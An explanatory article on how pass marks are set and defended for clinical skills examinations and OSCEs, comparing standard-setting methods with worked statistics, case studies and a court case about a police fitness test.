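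The researchers divided the operation into 45 steps and listed 77 possible errors. They classed 20 of these as sentinel errors, meaning that they could ruin the repair or seriously damage the shoulder. One group of residents took a standard course, and another also practised on a model shoulder. A third group had the same training as the second but had to reach a benchmark at each stage:

- at least 84 per cent on a written test of the steps and errors;
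- at least three of five knots that stretched less than 3 millimetres under a 15-pound load;
- a complete repair on the model with no more than four errors, of which at most one was a sentinel error.

Every resident then repaired a cadaver's shoulder, and reviewers scored the videos without knowing which training each resident had received. The final benchmark was a complete repair with no more than three errors, at most one of them a sentinel error. The researchers had set this benchmark in *The Bankart Performance Metrics Combined With a Cadaveric Shoulder* (2015), based on experienced surgeons' average performance.

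| Training | Residents | Average errors | Reached the final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard course | 14 | 5.9 | 4 (29%) |
| Model shoulder, no benchmarks | 14 | 5.0 | 5 (36%) |
| Model shoulder with benchmarks | 16 | 2.6 | 11 (69%) |

(The average errors leave out three residents who did not complete the repair.)

The share of residents who reached the final benchmark was about 2.4 times as high in the benchmark group as on the standard course. Angelo and colleagues report that the benchmark group was 5.5 times as likely to reach it, but that figure is an odds ratio.

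The residents on the standard course were also volunteers from a different weekend. The researchers randomly assigned residents only to the two groups that used the model, so comparing those groups is fairer. The difference between 11 of 16 and five of 14 could still be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, P of about 0.14). The benchmark group made fewer errors, but the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049).

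The trial gives some support for requiring trainees to reach a benchmark, but it does not show that the experts' average is the right one, because no group trained to a lower or higher level. If experienced surgeons' scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of them would miss the benchmark on any given attempt. The benchmark also allows one sentinel error, which a panel using the Patient Safety method might not accept.

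Yudkowsky and colleagues recommend that the experienced group consist of people with both suitable clinical experience and good scores on an objective test. Years of practice are a poor guide to how well someone performs, and experts may take shortcuts that would be unsafe for a beginner with less judgement. The group should also suit the trainees' stage. Experts may be a reasonable benchmark for surgeons about to work independently, but not for students learning to tie knots. Yudkowsky and colleagues also reject automatic formulas, such as the experts' average minus 1.5 standard deviations, or the point where the experts' and novices' curves cross.

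### How retesting adds false passes

Trainees who can retest as often as they like have more chances to pass by luck. If an unprepared trainee has probability p of passing each attempt, the chance of passing at least once in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a test has 20 items. An unprepared trainee performs each item correctly 75 per cent of the time, and a well-prepared trainee 95 per cent. If the items are independent, the results are:

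| Pass mark | Unprepared trainee passes first time | Unprepared trainee passes within five attempts | Well-prepared trainee fails first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 61.7% | 99.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 18 of 20 | 9.1% | 38.0% | 7.5% |
| 19 of 20 | 2.4% | 11.6% | 26.4% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 64.2% |

With a pass mark of 18, few unprepared trainees would pass on the first attempt, but more than a third would pass within five attempts. Raising the mark to 19 would cut that share to about one in nine, but more than a quarter of well-prepared trainees would fail their first attempt.

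These figures hold only if trainees learn nothing between attempts. In a mastery programme they practise before each retest, so someone who passes on the fifth attempt may well be prepared by then. In the shoulder trial, six of the 16 residents in the benchmark group failed their first test on the model, and two of those six passed a second test after more guided practice. This result alone cannot show how far those two passes were due to learning rather than luck.

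Trainees may also learn the test instead of the skill. Lineberry and colleagues describe a trainee who takes a test without preparing, just to see what is on it, then studies only enough to pass the next one. They mainly recommend a larger bank of questions and scenarios. Keeping the content secret matters less for a procedural checklist, which instructors hand out because they want trainees to learn every step. But a trainee who always meets the same simulated patient may still memorise that case without learning how to handle another.

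Organisers could also require two passes in a row. With a pass mark of 18, an unprepared trainee would pass both of two given attempts 0.8 per cent of the time, and a well-prepared trainee 85 per cent of the time. Both figures are better than the 2.4 and 74 per cent for a single test with a pass mark of 19. The improvement comes from having twice as much evidence about each trainee, which requires running twice as many tests.

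### What a higher pass mark costs

A false fail does less harm in mastery learning than in an ordinary examination, because it usually leads to another practice session rather than the loss of a place on the course. The contrasting-groups method's rule for balancing errors therefore justifies a higher pass mark. But extra sessions take up time that trainees and instructors could spend on patients or other skills. In Barsuk and colleagues' data, the higher marks would have required 91 more rounds of practice and retesting, even if everyone passed the next time.

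As with OSCE stations, each extra item that trainees must get right adds to the false fails. A well-prepared trainee who performs each of 14 such items correctly 97 per cent of the time would get them all right in only 65 per cent of attempts.

Lineberry and colleagues calculate that if trainees must pass five stations, each with a pass-or-fail reliability of 0.8, the overall reliability is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. If 0.8 is the chance of a correct decision at each station, a trainee who is competent at every station has a 33 per cent chance of passing all five, and one who is incompetent at every station has a 0.03 per cent chance. The problem in this example is therefore almost entirely false fails, and retesting can correct many of them if trainees need to repeat only the stations they failed.

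Once a high pass mark is in place, organisers struggle to find out whether a lower one would do, because nobody moves on with a lower score to provide a comparison. Lineberry and colleagues note that if trainees later struggle, an earlier pass mark may have been too low, but if they do well, a lower mark might have given the same result in less time. Letting some trainees through with lower scores would answer the question, but may be unethical when they are about to treat patients. Scores from before a programme raised its pass mark can provide a comparison without that risk.

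A high pass mark also does not guarantee that trainees will keep their skills. Programmes often test them immediately after training, when scores are likely to be highest. Lineberry and colleagues say that many activities that produce the best short-term results are the opposite of those that help people remember. If a skill is meant to become automatic, such as sewing stitches, they suggest testing whether trainees can do it while distracted. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommend keeping a separate pass mark for essential items in retests, because trainees who remember the minor steps may otherwise pass after forgetting a vital one.

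## How much does the choice of method change who passes?

Before their first full-time placement with patients, physical therapy students at Northwestern University take a test of bed mobility. Each student helps a simulated patient roll over, sit up, lie down and get into position in bed, while an examiner completes a 48-item checklist. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan and colleagues used four methods to set pass marks for this test, then applied each mark to the scores of 92 students from an earlier year.

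| Method | Pass mark | Past students who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 91 (98.9%) |
| Patient Safety, judged item by item | 72.5% of essential items, 65.9% of others | 90 (97.8%) |
| Patient Safety, judged by category | 85.0% of essential items, 66.1% of others | 89 (96.7%) |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 66 (71.7%) |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 56 (60.9%) |

A student needs 33 items to pass under the Angoff mark, 40 under the contrasting-groups mark and 42 under the borderline-group mark. Of the 92 students, 35 pass under the Angoff mark but fail under the borderline-group mark.

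Nine judges made the Angoff and Patient Safety judgements in a two-hour online meeting, without seeing past scores. A separate group of ten examiners rated 85 students for the other two methods. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the two groups rather than between the methods.

The same nine judges set both Patient Safety marks. When they considered the 14 essential items as a group, they expected a minimally competent student to get 85.0 per cent right. Their separate Angoff estimates for those items averaged 72.5 per cent. Asking about the items as a group instead of one by one raised the mark from 11 essential items to 12.

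### What the examiners were judging

Tappan and colleagues suspected that the examiners cared more about safety than about the total score. They tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a pass rating change with each score. The examiners passed 73 students and failed 12. Each extra point on the essential items multiplied the odds of a pass by about 19. The total score was not statistically significantly associated with the rating.

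The total includes the essential items, so the regression in effect compares students who got the same number of items right but missed different ones. Of two students with 42 items right, the one who missed more safety items was much more likely to fail.

Only 12 students failed, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.3 to 156.6. The total may also have mattered. Its estimated odds ratio was 1.83 per point, with an interval from 0.85 to 3.95, and if 1.83 were correct, ten more points would multiply the odds of a pass by more than 400. The examiners completed the checklist and the global rating together, so one may have influenced the other.

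If safety did weigh heavily, that would help explain the high borderline-group mark. An examiner could have rated a student as borderline because of one or two unsafe actions, even if the student did nearly everything else correctly. The borderline students averaged 86.1 per cent, only two points below the earlier class's average of 88.1. Using the borderline average as the pass mark fails many students who were safe but missed minor items.

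Tappan and colleagues prefer the Patient Safety method because it gives extra weight to safety and would have passed nearly everyone. But it may be more lenient than the examiners, who failed 14 per cent of their students. The stricter Patient Safety marks would have failed 3 per cent of the earlier class. That class may have been better, but someone at the judges' meeting commented that a student who made more than one safety error would fall below minimal competence, and the 85 per cent mark allows two.

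Counting a high pass rate in a method's favour is also somewhat at odds with the researchers' reason for leaving out the Hofstee method. They left it out because relative standards did not suit a course in which everyone should eventually become competent, and choosing among absolute methods by their pass rates reintroduces a relative element.

### Why a small gap can matter

When two methods give different pass marks, the number of results that change depends on how far apart the marks are and how many candidates score between them. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* (Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for a procedure in which a doctor uses a thin catheter to give a newborn baby surfactant, a substance that helps keep the lungs open, while the baby continues to breathe. Forty learners performed the procedure on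 a simulator and were scored out of 50.

Five experts using the Angoff method set a pass mark of 70.6 per cent, or about 35 points. The contrasting-groups mark was 33 points, or 66 per cent. The researchers report a borderline-group mark of 31.70, or 63.4 per cent, but their results table gives that figure as the average of all 40 performances. The 13 borderline performances averaged 29.42, or 58.8 per cent. The three pass marks therefore spanned nearly 12 percentage points, not the seven the article reports.

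The 40 scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If they followed a bell curve, about 65 per cent of learners would reach 29.42 and 29 per cent would reach 35. Moving from the lower mark to the higher one would therefore change more than a third of the results, nearly the same share as at Northwestern, where the marks were 18 percentage points apart.

The contrasting-groups mark also depended on which learners counted as experienced. It was 33 when the researchers counted the six who had done this procedure more than five times, and fell to 31 when they instead counted the 17 who had inserted a breathing tube more than ten times.

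Rostoker and colleagues recommend a pass mark of 35 points because a higher mark should make care safer, and because learners who fail get more practice. These are reasons to accept more false fails, and they would apply whichever method had given the highest mark. At 35 points, at least one performance that both assessors had passed would fail, since the lowest score in that group was 32.

In *Setting pass scores for assessment of technical performance by surgical trainees* (2016), the choice of method had much less effect on who passed. The researchers used data from 513 first-year residents on an eight-station test to set pass marks with the contrasting-groups, borderline-group and borderline-regression methods. The three methods gave the same decision for 95.5 per cent of the 133 general surgery residents, or all but six. All three use judgements of real performances, so their results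 can be expected to differ less from each other than from Angoff results. For the same reason, examiners who were too strict could raise all three marks together.

### Imagining a different candidate

In *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, Dwyer and colleagues examined a six-station sports medicine OSCE that both junior and senior orthopaedic residents took. Eighteen judges used a yes-or-no Angoff method, imagining a borderline junior resident and a borderline senior resident separately.

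| Residents | Angoff | Borderline group | Borderline regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 57% | 53% | 53% |
| Junior | 36% | 53% | 53% |

The borderline methods set the same pass mark for juniors and seniors because the researchers calculated it from both groups together. No senior resident failed under any of the three methods. Of the 21 juniors, one failed under the Angoff method and six failed under each borderline method. Under an earlier rule, which required a competent performance at four of the six stations, 13 had failed.

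The judges had lowered their expectations for juniors, while the borderline methods had no separate junior standard, so the 17-point gap for juniors does not mean that either method measured badly. The yes-or-no question may also have widened the gap by rounding juniors' low chances down to zero.

Dwyer and colleagues consider it unacceptable for nearly 30 per cent of juniors to fail, and favour the Angoff marks. Whether they are right depends on the examination's purpose, which they describe in two ways. A separate junior mark makes sense if the examination is meant to identify residents who are behind their peers. But if it is meant to establish a minimal level of competence in sports medicine, six failures may be correct, because the programme assumed that juniors could not become competent in one rotation.

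### Replacing a fixed 70 per cent

Xavier University School of Medicine in Aruba had long used a pass mark of 70 per cent for its OSCEs. *Comparing Standard Setting Methods for Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Dwivedi, Vijayashankar and colleagues, 2020) compared that mark with four alternatives on examinations covering three organ systems, with five stations each. Its relative standard was 70 per cent of the 95th-percentile score, the score that only the top 5 per cent of students exceed. The table gives each pass mark, with the share of students who would fail in brackets.

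| Method | Heart and circulation (65 students) | Digestive system (53) | Respiratory system (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | 70.0 (83.1%) | 70.0 (50.9%) | 70.0 (63.6%) |
| Borderline group | 64.5 (56.9%) | 66.3 (34.0%) | 66.1 (41.8%) |
| Borderline regression | 64.9 (56.9%) | 65.3 (28.3%) | 65.6 (36.4%) |
| Angoff | 55.9 (9.2%) | 59.7 (11.3%) | 57.9 (7.3%) |
| Relative standard | 53.0 (4.6%) | 57.0 (7.5%) | 53.0 (1.8%) |

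In the heart examination, moving from Angoff to borderline regression raised the pass mark by nine points and the number of failures from 6 to 37. Many students had similar scores, and the examiners used the borderline ratings freely, giving one of the two to between 19 and 41 of the 65 students at each station. The borderline-group mark of 64.5 was almost the same as the class average of 64.4, so a high failure rate was inevitable.

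The six Angoff judges, who chaired clinical departments, expected a borderline student to score nearly nine points less than the students whom the examiners rated borderline actually scored. Either group could have been wrong about where competence begins, and the scores alone cannot show which.

Skewed scores added a smaller difference. At one station, a few borderline students scored far below the others, so Dwivedi and colleagues used the group's median of 70 instead of its mean. Borderline regression gave 65.5 there. The examination mark was the average of five stations, so this 4.5-point difference changed it by just under one point.

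Borderline regression can set a higher pass mark than a fixed 70 per cent. *A Comparison of the Checklist Scoring Systems, Global Rating Systems* reports that it gave station pass marks of 72.8 to 77.4 per cent in a family medicine OSCE at a Saudi medical school. At the average pass mark of 74.4 per cent, 16.7 per cent of the 319 students would have failed.

### Changing the method or changing the judges

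Angoff marks were much lower than borderline marks at Northwestern and in Aruba, but higher in the surfactant study. *Defensibility, credibility and feasibility of three standard setting procedures for OSCE* (Tor, MacNish and colleagues, 2011) also found them higher at most stations. *A comparison of standard-setting procedures for an OSCE in undergraduate medical education* (2000) found that the two methods gave similar results at Dalhousie University in Canada. Organisers therefore cannot correct for the choice of method by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

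Tor and colleagues removed differences between panels by having the same five examiners use the modified Angoff, borderline-group and borderline-regression methods for nine stations, which 209 students took. Agreement between Angoff and the borderline methods on who passed was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.488 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). So examiners' predictions of how a borderline student will perform can lead to different pass decisions than their own later ratings of real students.

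The choice of judges can also change the pass mark. *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices* describes a study in which five British medical schools used the Angoff method for the same six-station OSCE and set markedly different pass marks. A student could have failed at one school with a performance that would have passed at another. A follow-up study suggested that borderline methods might not remove this variation. When a comparison gives each method its own panel, as at Northwestern, a difference that seems to come from the method may therefore come from the judges.

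### What disagreement proves

Researchers disagree about whether different methods should give the same pass mark. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, quote the measurement researcher Robert Brennan, who saw "little logical or empirical justification" for assuming that they should. Others have replied that anyone who refuses to compare methods must give a reason for preferring one, because otherwise there are no grounds for accepting any of them.

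Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different cases. The two junior marks in Dwyer and colleagues' study represent different expectations, so they should not be expected to match. In Tor and colleagues' study, the examiners were trying to locate borderline performance on the same stations with each method. If they had the same standard in mind throughout, at least one mark was wrong whenever the marks differed. The difference does not show which one was wrong, or settle whether pass marks in general are arbitrary.

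Evidence from outside the examination could help in choosing between methods. *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* (2017) compared supervisors' later ratings of the 133 general surgery residents' technical skill. In the second year, residents who had passed had better ratings than those who had failed, whichever of the three methods was used to set the pass mark. In the fourth year, the difference was still statistically significant only with the contrasting-groups method.

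That is a weak reason to prefer contrasting groups. The methods disagreed about only six residents, and fourth-year ratings were available for just 76 of the 133. The researchers say the other methods remain credible. Better evidence would come from finding a test on which the methods disagreed about many people and following those people into practice.

### Averaging, reporting a range or choosing by purpose

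Dwivedi and colleagues propose averaging the Angoff and borderline-regression marks. Across the three organ systems, they report an average of 58 for Angoff and 62 for borderline regression, which gives a combined mark of 60. But the regression marks in their results average about 65, which would make the combined mark 61.6. If scores in the heart examination follow a bell curve, the higher mark raises the failure rate from about 27 to 35 per cent. Applying one combined mark to all three systems would also bring back a fixed-percentage pass mark.

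Averaging two pass marks works well when the methods aim at the same standard and their errors are independent. If each mark has a standard error of 3 points, the average has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Averaging does not help when the methods aim at different standards. At Northwestern, the average of the Angoff and borderline-group marks would be 77 per cent, or 37 of the 48 items. Neither panel chose that mark, and a student could reach it after missing 11 of the 14 safety items.

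*Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (2017) proposes giving more weight to methods with stronger evidence behind their procedures and results. This is better than weighting a well-run panel and a poorly run one equally. But someone still has to decide how much each kind of evidence counts, and a weighted average can combine two different standards.

Choosing a method by the test's purpose deals with that problem. Tappan and colleagues recommend asking what competence means for the particular test, and how the pass mark will affect patients, learners and staff. If one unsafe action should prevent a pass, organisers need separate safety requirements, even if they average several pass marks for the total score. If all parts of the task matter equally, Angoff or a borderline method may suit the test better. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges wants organisers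 to document why they chose their method. Ideally, they should do this before they see the pass rates.

A second method is still useful as a check. Tavakol and colleagues suggest comparing pass marks as a "reality check" when one seems too high or too low. If the marks differ widely, organisers should review the definition of the borderline candidate, the distribution of scores and the items that candidates missed before averaging the results.

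Organisers can also report the range of pass marks and the number of candidates whose result depends on which mark is used. That number was 35 of 92 at Northwestern and six of 133 among the surgical residents. The range cannot replace a single pass mark, since each candidate still needs a decision, but it shows where more evidence would be most useful. A school could give those candidates extra stations before deciding, which is much more practical for six people than for 35.

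## What makes a pass mark defensible?

A candidate who fails by one point may reasonably ask why the pass mark was not one point lower, when another method or panel could have produced a different mark. Gene Glass, an American education researcher, argued that nobody had a good answer. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he wrote that every attempt he knew of "is either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He published the argument as a journal article in 1978, and other testing specialists soon replied.

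One expert told Glass that he always required two-thirds of the items to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", while others required 70 or 90 per cent. Glass also cites an American reading test on which 56 per cent of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "firm" and 88 per cent could pick out "girl", although both items tested the same spelling pattern. A fixed percentage can therefore be too strict or too lenient even for one narrow skill.

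Glass also criticised more careful methods. In a 1972 experiment, James Block taught matrix algebra to 91 pupils in groups, which continued until they could answer 65, 75, 85 or 95 per cent of the questions on a test. Pupils taught to the 95 per cent level later knew the most algebra, but those taught to the 85 per cent level liked it best. These results are useful, but to choose between the levels a school would still have to make a value judgement about how much liking algebra matters compared with knowing it. The formula for contrasting groups also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much worse a false pass is than a false fail.

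Glass thought an arbitrary mark could be worse than none. In 1975, a Florida school district stopped defining pupils as "mentally retarded" by an IQ below 75 and adopted a definition that combined several cut-offs, which far fewer pupils met. Regular classes filled with pupils whom the teachers had no training or materials to teach, and after a chaotic month the district went back to the old definition. Glass would have reduced the share of pupils in special classes slightly, from 10 per cent to 7 or 8, and watched what happened. More generally, he wanted educators to judge whether results were getting better or worse instead of whether they were good enough. He accepted that someone would still have to decide how large a decline to tolerate.

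### Judgement without caprice

The most widely adopted reply to the charge that pass marks are arbitrary came from James Popham in 1978. Shepard explains in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980) that the reply distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary". A pass mark is arbitrary in that it depends on judgement, but it need not be thoughtless. A panel that studies the tasks, argues about them and gives its reasons is using judgement more carefully than an expert who always asks for 70 per cent.

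Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard accepts this only if the test provides valid information for the decision, someone will make pass-or-fail decisions anyway, and the benefits of a standard outweigh the harm from misclassifying people.

Medical licensing can meet these conditions. A regulator has to decide whether each doctor may practise, and Glass's alternative of tracking improvement does not settle that decision. His alternative works better for judging a school or a teaching programme, where nobody has to pass or fail an individual. Shepard recommends avoiding pass marks for many evaluations of that kind, and notes that Glass's work began with a grant to study large-scale assessments.

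Popham's reply does not explain why two careful panels can choose different marks. Many specialists responded by giving up the idea that a panel estimates a correct mark. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), compares standard setting to due process in law and defines it as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that leads to a number. Under this definition, a failed candidate can check whether the panel followed the rules. But a sound procedure is only part of a defence, because a panel could follow every rule and still choose a mark that lets unsafe people through.

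### Kane's argument

Michael Kane bases his answer on his distinction between a performance standard, the level of competence required, and a pass mark, the score that represents it. In *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994), he writes that a pass-or-fail decision assumes both that the mark corresponds to the standard and that the standard suits the decision's purpose.

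Either assumption can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose a school requires new doctors to be able to keep a collapsed patient alive until help arrives, and sets the pass mark at 14 of 20 checklist items. If candidates who score 14 often leave the patient's airway blocked, the mark is too low to show that a candidate meets the standard. If new doctors at the local hospital have to lead the resuscitation team themselves, the standard is too low for the job, even if everyone who scores 14 meets it.

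Data can help with both problems but cannot alone determine how much competence is enough. In a later article in The Bar Examiner, a magazine about admission to the American legal profession, Kane wrote that those responsible for policy must ultimately decide on the standard.

Organisers can support a pass mark with three kinds of evidence. One is procedural evidence, which shows how the panel worked. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges recommends recording the judges' qualifications and experience and collecting their feedback on the training. For the resuscitation station, the school might show that 12 emergency doctors and nurses agreed on a description of a borderline candidate and practised on another checklist before making their estimates. This would not prove that 14 is the right pass mark. But if the school had lowered the mark after learning that a professor's son had scored 13,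 that alone would discredit the mark.

Internal evidence concerns whether the judgements are consistent. If the 12 judges' totals had a standard deviation of 1.5 items, the standard error of their average would be about 0.4 items, so a similar panel would probably choose nearly the same mark. The school could also check whether the judges gave lower estimates for harder items. These checks can reveal a careless panel, but not an error that all the judges share.

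External evidence comes from outside the panel's judgements. The school could give candidates who scored between 11 and 17 a longer resuscitation exercise, with assessors who did not know their scores. If most of those with 14 or more kept the patient alive and most of the others did not, the result would support a pass mark of 14. It would be stronger evidence than agreement with a second standard-setting method, because both methods might rest on the same mistaken idea of competence.

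A simpler external check is to compare the pass mark and pass rate with those of earlier examinations. The Academy recommends such a "sense check", especially for a new examination or method, but reports that experts disagree about when and how to do it. If the panel worked properly, its mark should not need revisiting. Organisers who do check could decide beforehand which results would trigger a review, so that they do not review the mark only when they dislike the results.

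### Results near the pass mark

Even a well-placed pass mark produces some wrong results, because each candidate's score contains measurement error. Classification accuracy is the share of candidates who get the result their error-free scores would give them. Classification consistency is the share who would get the same result on two equivalent versions of the examination. Organisers can measure consistency by testing candidates twice, but they have to estimate accuracy with a statistical model, because nobody knows a candidate's error-free score.

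Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the standard error of measurement is 4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chances are:

| Candidate's error-free score | Chance of passing | Chance of the same result on two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2.3% | 95.6% |
| 61 | 15.9% | 73.3% |
| 63 | 30.9% | 57.3% |
| 65 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 67 | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| 69 | 84.1% | 73.3% |
| 73 | 97.7% | 95.6% |

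A candidate who would score 67 without measurement error deserves to pass but would fail about three times in ten. The organisers see only the actual score, and an actual score of 67 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 59 to 75. Shepard observes that people just above and just below a pass mark are virtually indistinguishable, even when the test reliably separates those well above it from those well below.

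The effect of moving the pass mark depends on who takes the examination. Suppose 1,000 candidates have an average score of 72 and a standard deviation of 10, and the standard error of measurement is 4, which implies a reliability of 0.84. If error-free scores and errors both follow bell curves, about 220 candidates have error-free scores below a pass mark of 65, and about a quarter of all candidates would score within 4 points of it.

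| Pass mark | False passes | False fails | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (one standard error lower) | 99 | 12 | 88.9% |
| 65 | 41 | 60 | 89.9% |
| 69 (one standard error higher) | 9 | 169 | 82.2% |

Raising the mark by one standard error prevents 32 false passes but causes 109 more false fails, which is worthwhile only if a false pass does at least 3.4 times as much harm as a false fail. Lowering the mark by the same amount prevents 48 false fails but causes 58 more false passes. The Academy asks examining bodies to have an explicit policy on the relative consequences of the two errors, so that any such adjustment has a stated reason.

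With the mark at 65, classification consistency is about 86 per cent, so around 140 of the 1,000 candidates would pass one version and fail the other. These calculations don't show that 65 is the right mark, because a test can sort people very accurately around a mark that is too high or too low.

### Professional testing standards

In the United States, the main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three organisations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish jointly. By Cizek's account, the 1985 edition required organisers to:

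- describe how misclassification rates change with the share of test takers who belong in each category;
- explain the purpose of the test and summarise the evidence for interpreting its scores, including the validity of the pass mark;
- document the standard-setting method, the reasons for the pass mark and the judges' qualifications.

It also listed the standard error of measurement at or near the pass mark, but only as a secondary requirement. The tables above suggest that it deserved a higher priority, since a candidate who failed by two points needs the standard error to judge how secure that result is.

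The current edition of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published in 2014, asks for estimates of classification consistency and, where feasible, for data linking test scores to the performance that matters. For professional credentialing tests, it says the pass mark should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation requires, and organisers should not adjust it to control how many people pass.

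### New pass marks at a Californian medical school

*Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows how a school can gather this kind of evidence. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) must take an eight-station OSCE before their final year. At each 15-minute station, a simulated patient fills in a checklist covering history taking, physical examination and interaction with the patient. The school averages the scores for each area across the stations, and students must reach a pass mark in every area as well as overall.

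Until 2010, the school used a relative standard, setting each pass mark two standard deviations below the average, and about 8 per cent of students failed. The school decided that this was too lenient and introduced fixed pass marks of around 60 per cent for each area and 65 per cent overall. In most of the next five years, nearly 30 per cent failed. Students complained, and staff had to provide a lot of extra teaching.

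In 2016, six clinicians used the modified Angoff method, with discussion and data on earlier students, to set new marks.

| | Mark in 2015 | Failed in 2015 | Mark in 2016 | Failed in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 60% | 6 | 60% | 5 |
| Physical examination | 58% | 52 | 48% | 5 |
| Interaction with the patient | 60% | 3 | 63% | 0 |
| Overall score | 65% | 9 | 57% | 0 |
| **Failed at least one** | | **56 (29%)** | | **8 (5%)** |

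The new marks explain only part of the fall from 29 to 5 per cent, because those figures come from two different year groups. When Lee and colleagues applied both sets of marks to 170 students from the 2016 group, the old marks would have failed 28 (16 per cent) and the new ones failed seven (4 per cent). The rest of the fall presumably reflects differences between the two years' students or examinations.

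The procedural evidence is fairly good. The judges had experience supervising students, and the article describes their training and discussions in detail. However, four of the six found it hard to define minimal competence. All six also co-wrote the article, so they helped to evaluate their own pass marks, and two co-directed the examination.

As internal evidence, the researchers report an agreement of 0.98 between the judges, where 1 is perfect. The pass marks for each area of each station also correlated at 0.78 with students' performance on it. Both figures are high, but the judges had discussed their estimates and seen earlier students' results, which would tend to bring the marks closer to the data. The mark for physical examination, for example, fell from 51.4 to 47.5 per cent between the first and final rounds. Even the first-round mark was well below the old mark of 58, so the judges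 thought the old mark was too high before they saw any results.

For external evidence, Lee and colleagues compared students who passed under both sets of marks, students who failed under both, and the 21 who failed only under the old marks. The groups differed significantly on six of eight other measures, including a national knowledge test and supervisors' ratings. The 21 students did about as well as those who passed under both, except in their ratings for one placement. The paper's conclusion that the new marks produced no false passes is too strong, because a comparison with only 21 students can easily miss a real difference.

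The national clinical skills examination, which was also an OSCE, provided a more direct test. Seven of the 170 students failed it. The old marks would have identified two of them, and the new marks identified one. Of the 163 who passed, the old marks would have failed 26 and the new marks failed six. The new marks therefore spared 20 students extra teaching that they apparently did not need but missed one more student who went on to fail, a trade-off many schools would accept.

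The association between the new pass-or-fail results and the national results could easily be due to chance (P = 0.17), so the study provides little external evidence for the exact position of the new marks. This doesn't necessarily count against the marks. Students who failed at UCLA probably had extra teaching before the national examination, which could have helped them pass it even if the UCLA result was correct. The national examination also assessed written notes and spoken English, and three of the students who failed it had taken it after its passing level rose.

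Lee and colleagues also count the lower failure rate as evidence of validity. Fewer failures are a benefit only if the additional students who pass are competent, and a school could achieve the same reduction by choosing any low pass mark. They report a reliability of 0.80 for the examination but no standard error near the pass marks. A standard error would have been especially useful for the physical examination score, which uses fewer items than the total score and is probably less reliable.

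### A running test for transit police

Courts have also examined pass marks, usually because one group failed more often than another. The Third Circuit's *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999) concerned a test that required applicants to Philadelphia's public transport police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 per cent of men and 6.7 per cent of women passed. Five women who had failed sued the transport authority, known as SEPTA, and the federal government sued it separately.

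Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, had designed the test for SEPTA. He spent about 20 hours riding the trains with officers and consulted 20 experienced officers, who thought officers should be able to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. He rejected that standard because anybody could meet it. He first decided that the job required an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, then lowered this to 42.5 because the higher figure would have excluded so many women. The 12-minute limit corresponds to 42.5.

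The trial judge found for SEPTA, relying partly on studies in which fitter officers made more arrests. In 1999, the appeals court ruled that the judge had applied the wrong legal test. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer whose cutoff disproportionately excludes a protected group must show that the cutoff measures the "minimum qualifications necessary" to do the job successfully. An expert's judgement was not enough to prove this, and neither were studies showing that "more is better", because such studies could justify any cutoff, however high. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether SEPTA could justify the 12-minute limit under the correct test.

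After another hearing, the trial judge again found for SEPTA, and this time the Third Circuit agreed, by two votes to one, in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). The majority relied on a study of 12 job standards, in which people who passed the run had success rates of 70 to 90 per cent, compared with 5 to 20 per cent for those who failed it. The majority accepted that "minimum qualifications necessary" meant "likely to be able to do the job", and rejected the women's argument that the cutoff could not be a minimum if some people who failed the run could still do the job. It added that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass after moderate training.

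The dissenting judge, Theodore McKee, pointed out that serving officers had regularly failed to meet the same fitness level with no demonstrable effect on public safety. Through a clerical error, SEPTA had also hired a woman who had failed the run, and it later nominated her for awards such as Officer of the Year.

The study of job standards is good evidence that the run measured something relevant, but weaker evidence for a limit of exactly 12 minutes, because the people who failed could have had times ranging from 12 minutes and 10 seconds to 16 minutes. If the slowest runners accounted for most of the poor results, a limit of 13 minutes might have protected the public equally well. Like a comparison between novices and experts, the study provided little evidence about people near the cutoff. The court accepted it as legally sufficient, which required less than showing that no more lenient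 cutoff would do.

### Unequal pass rates in a British examination

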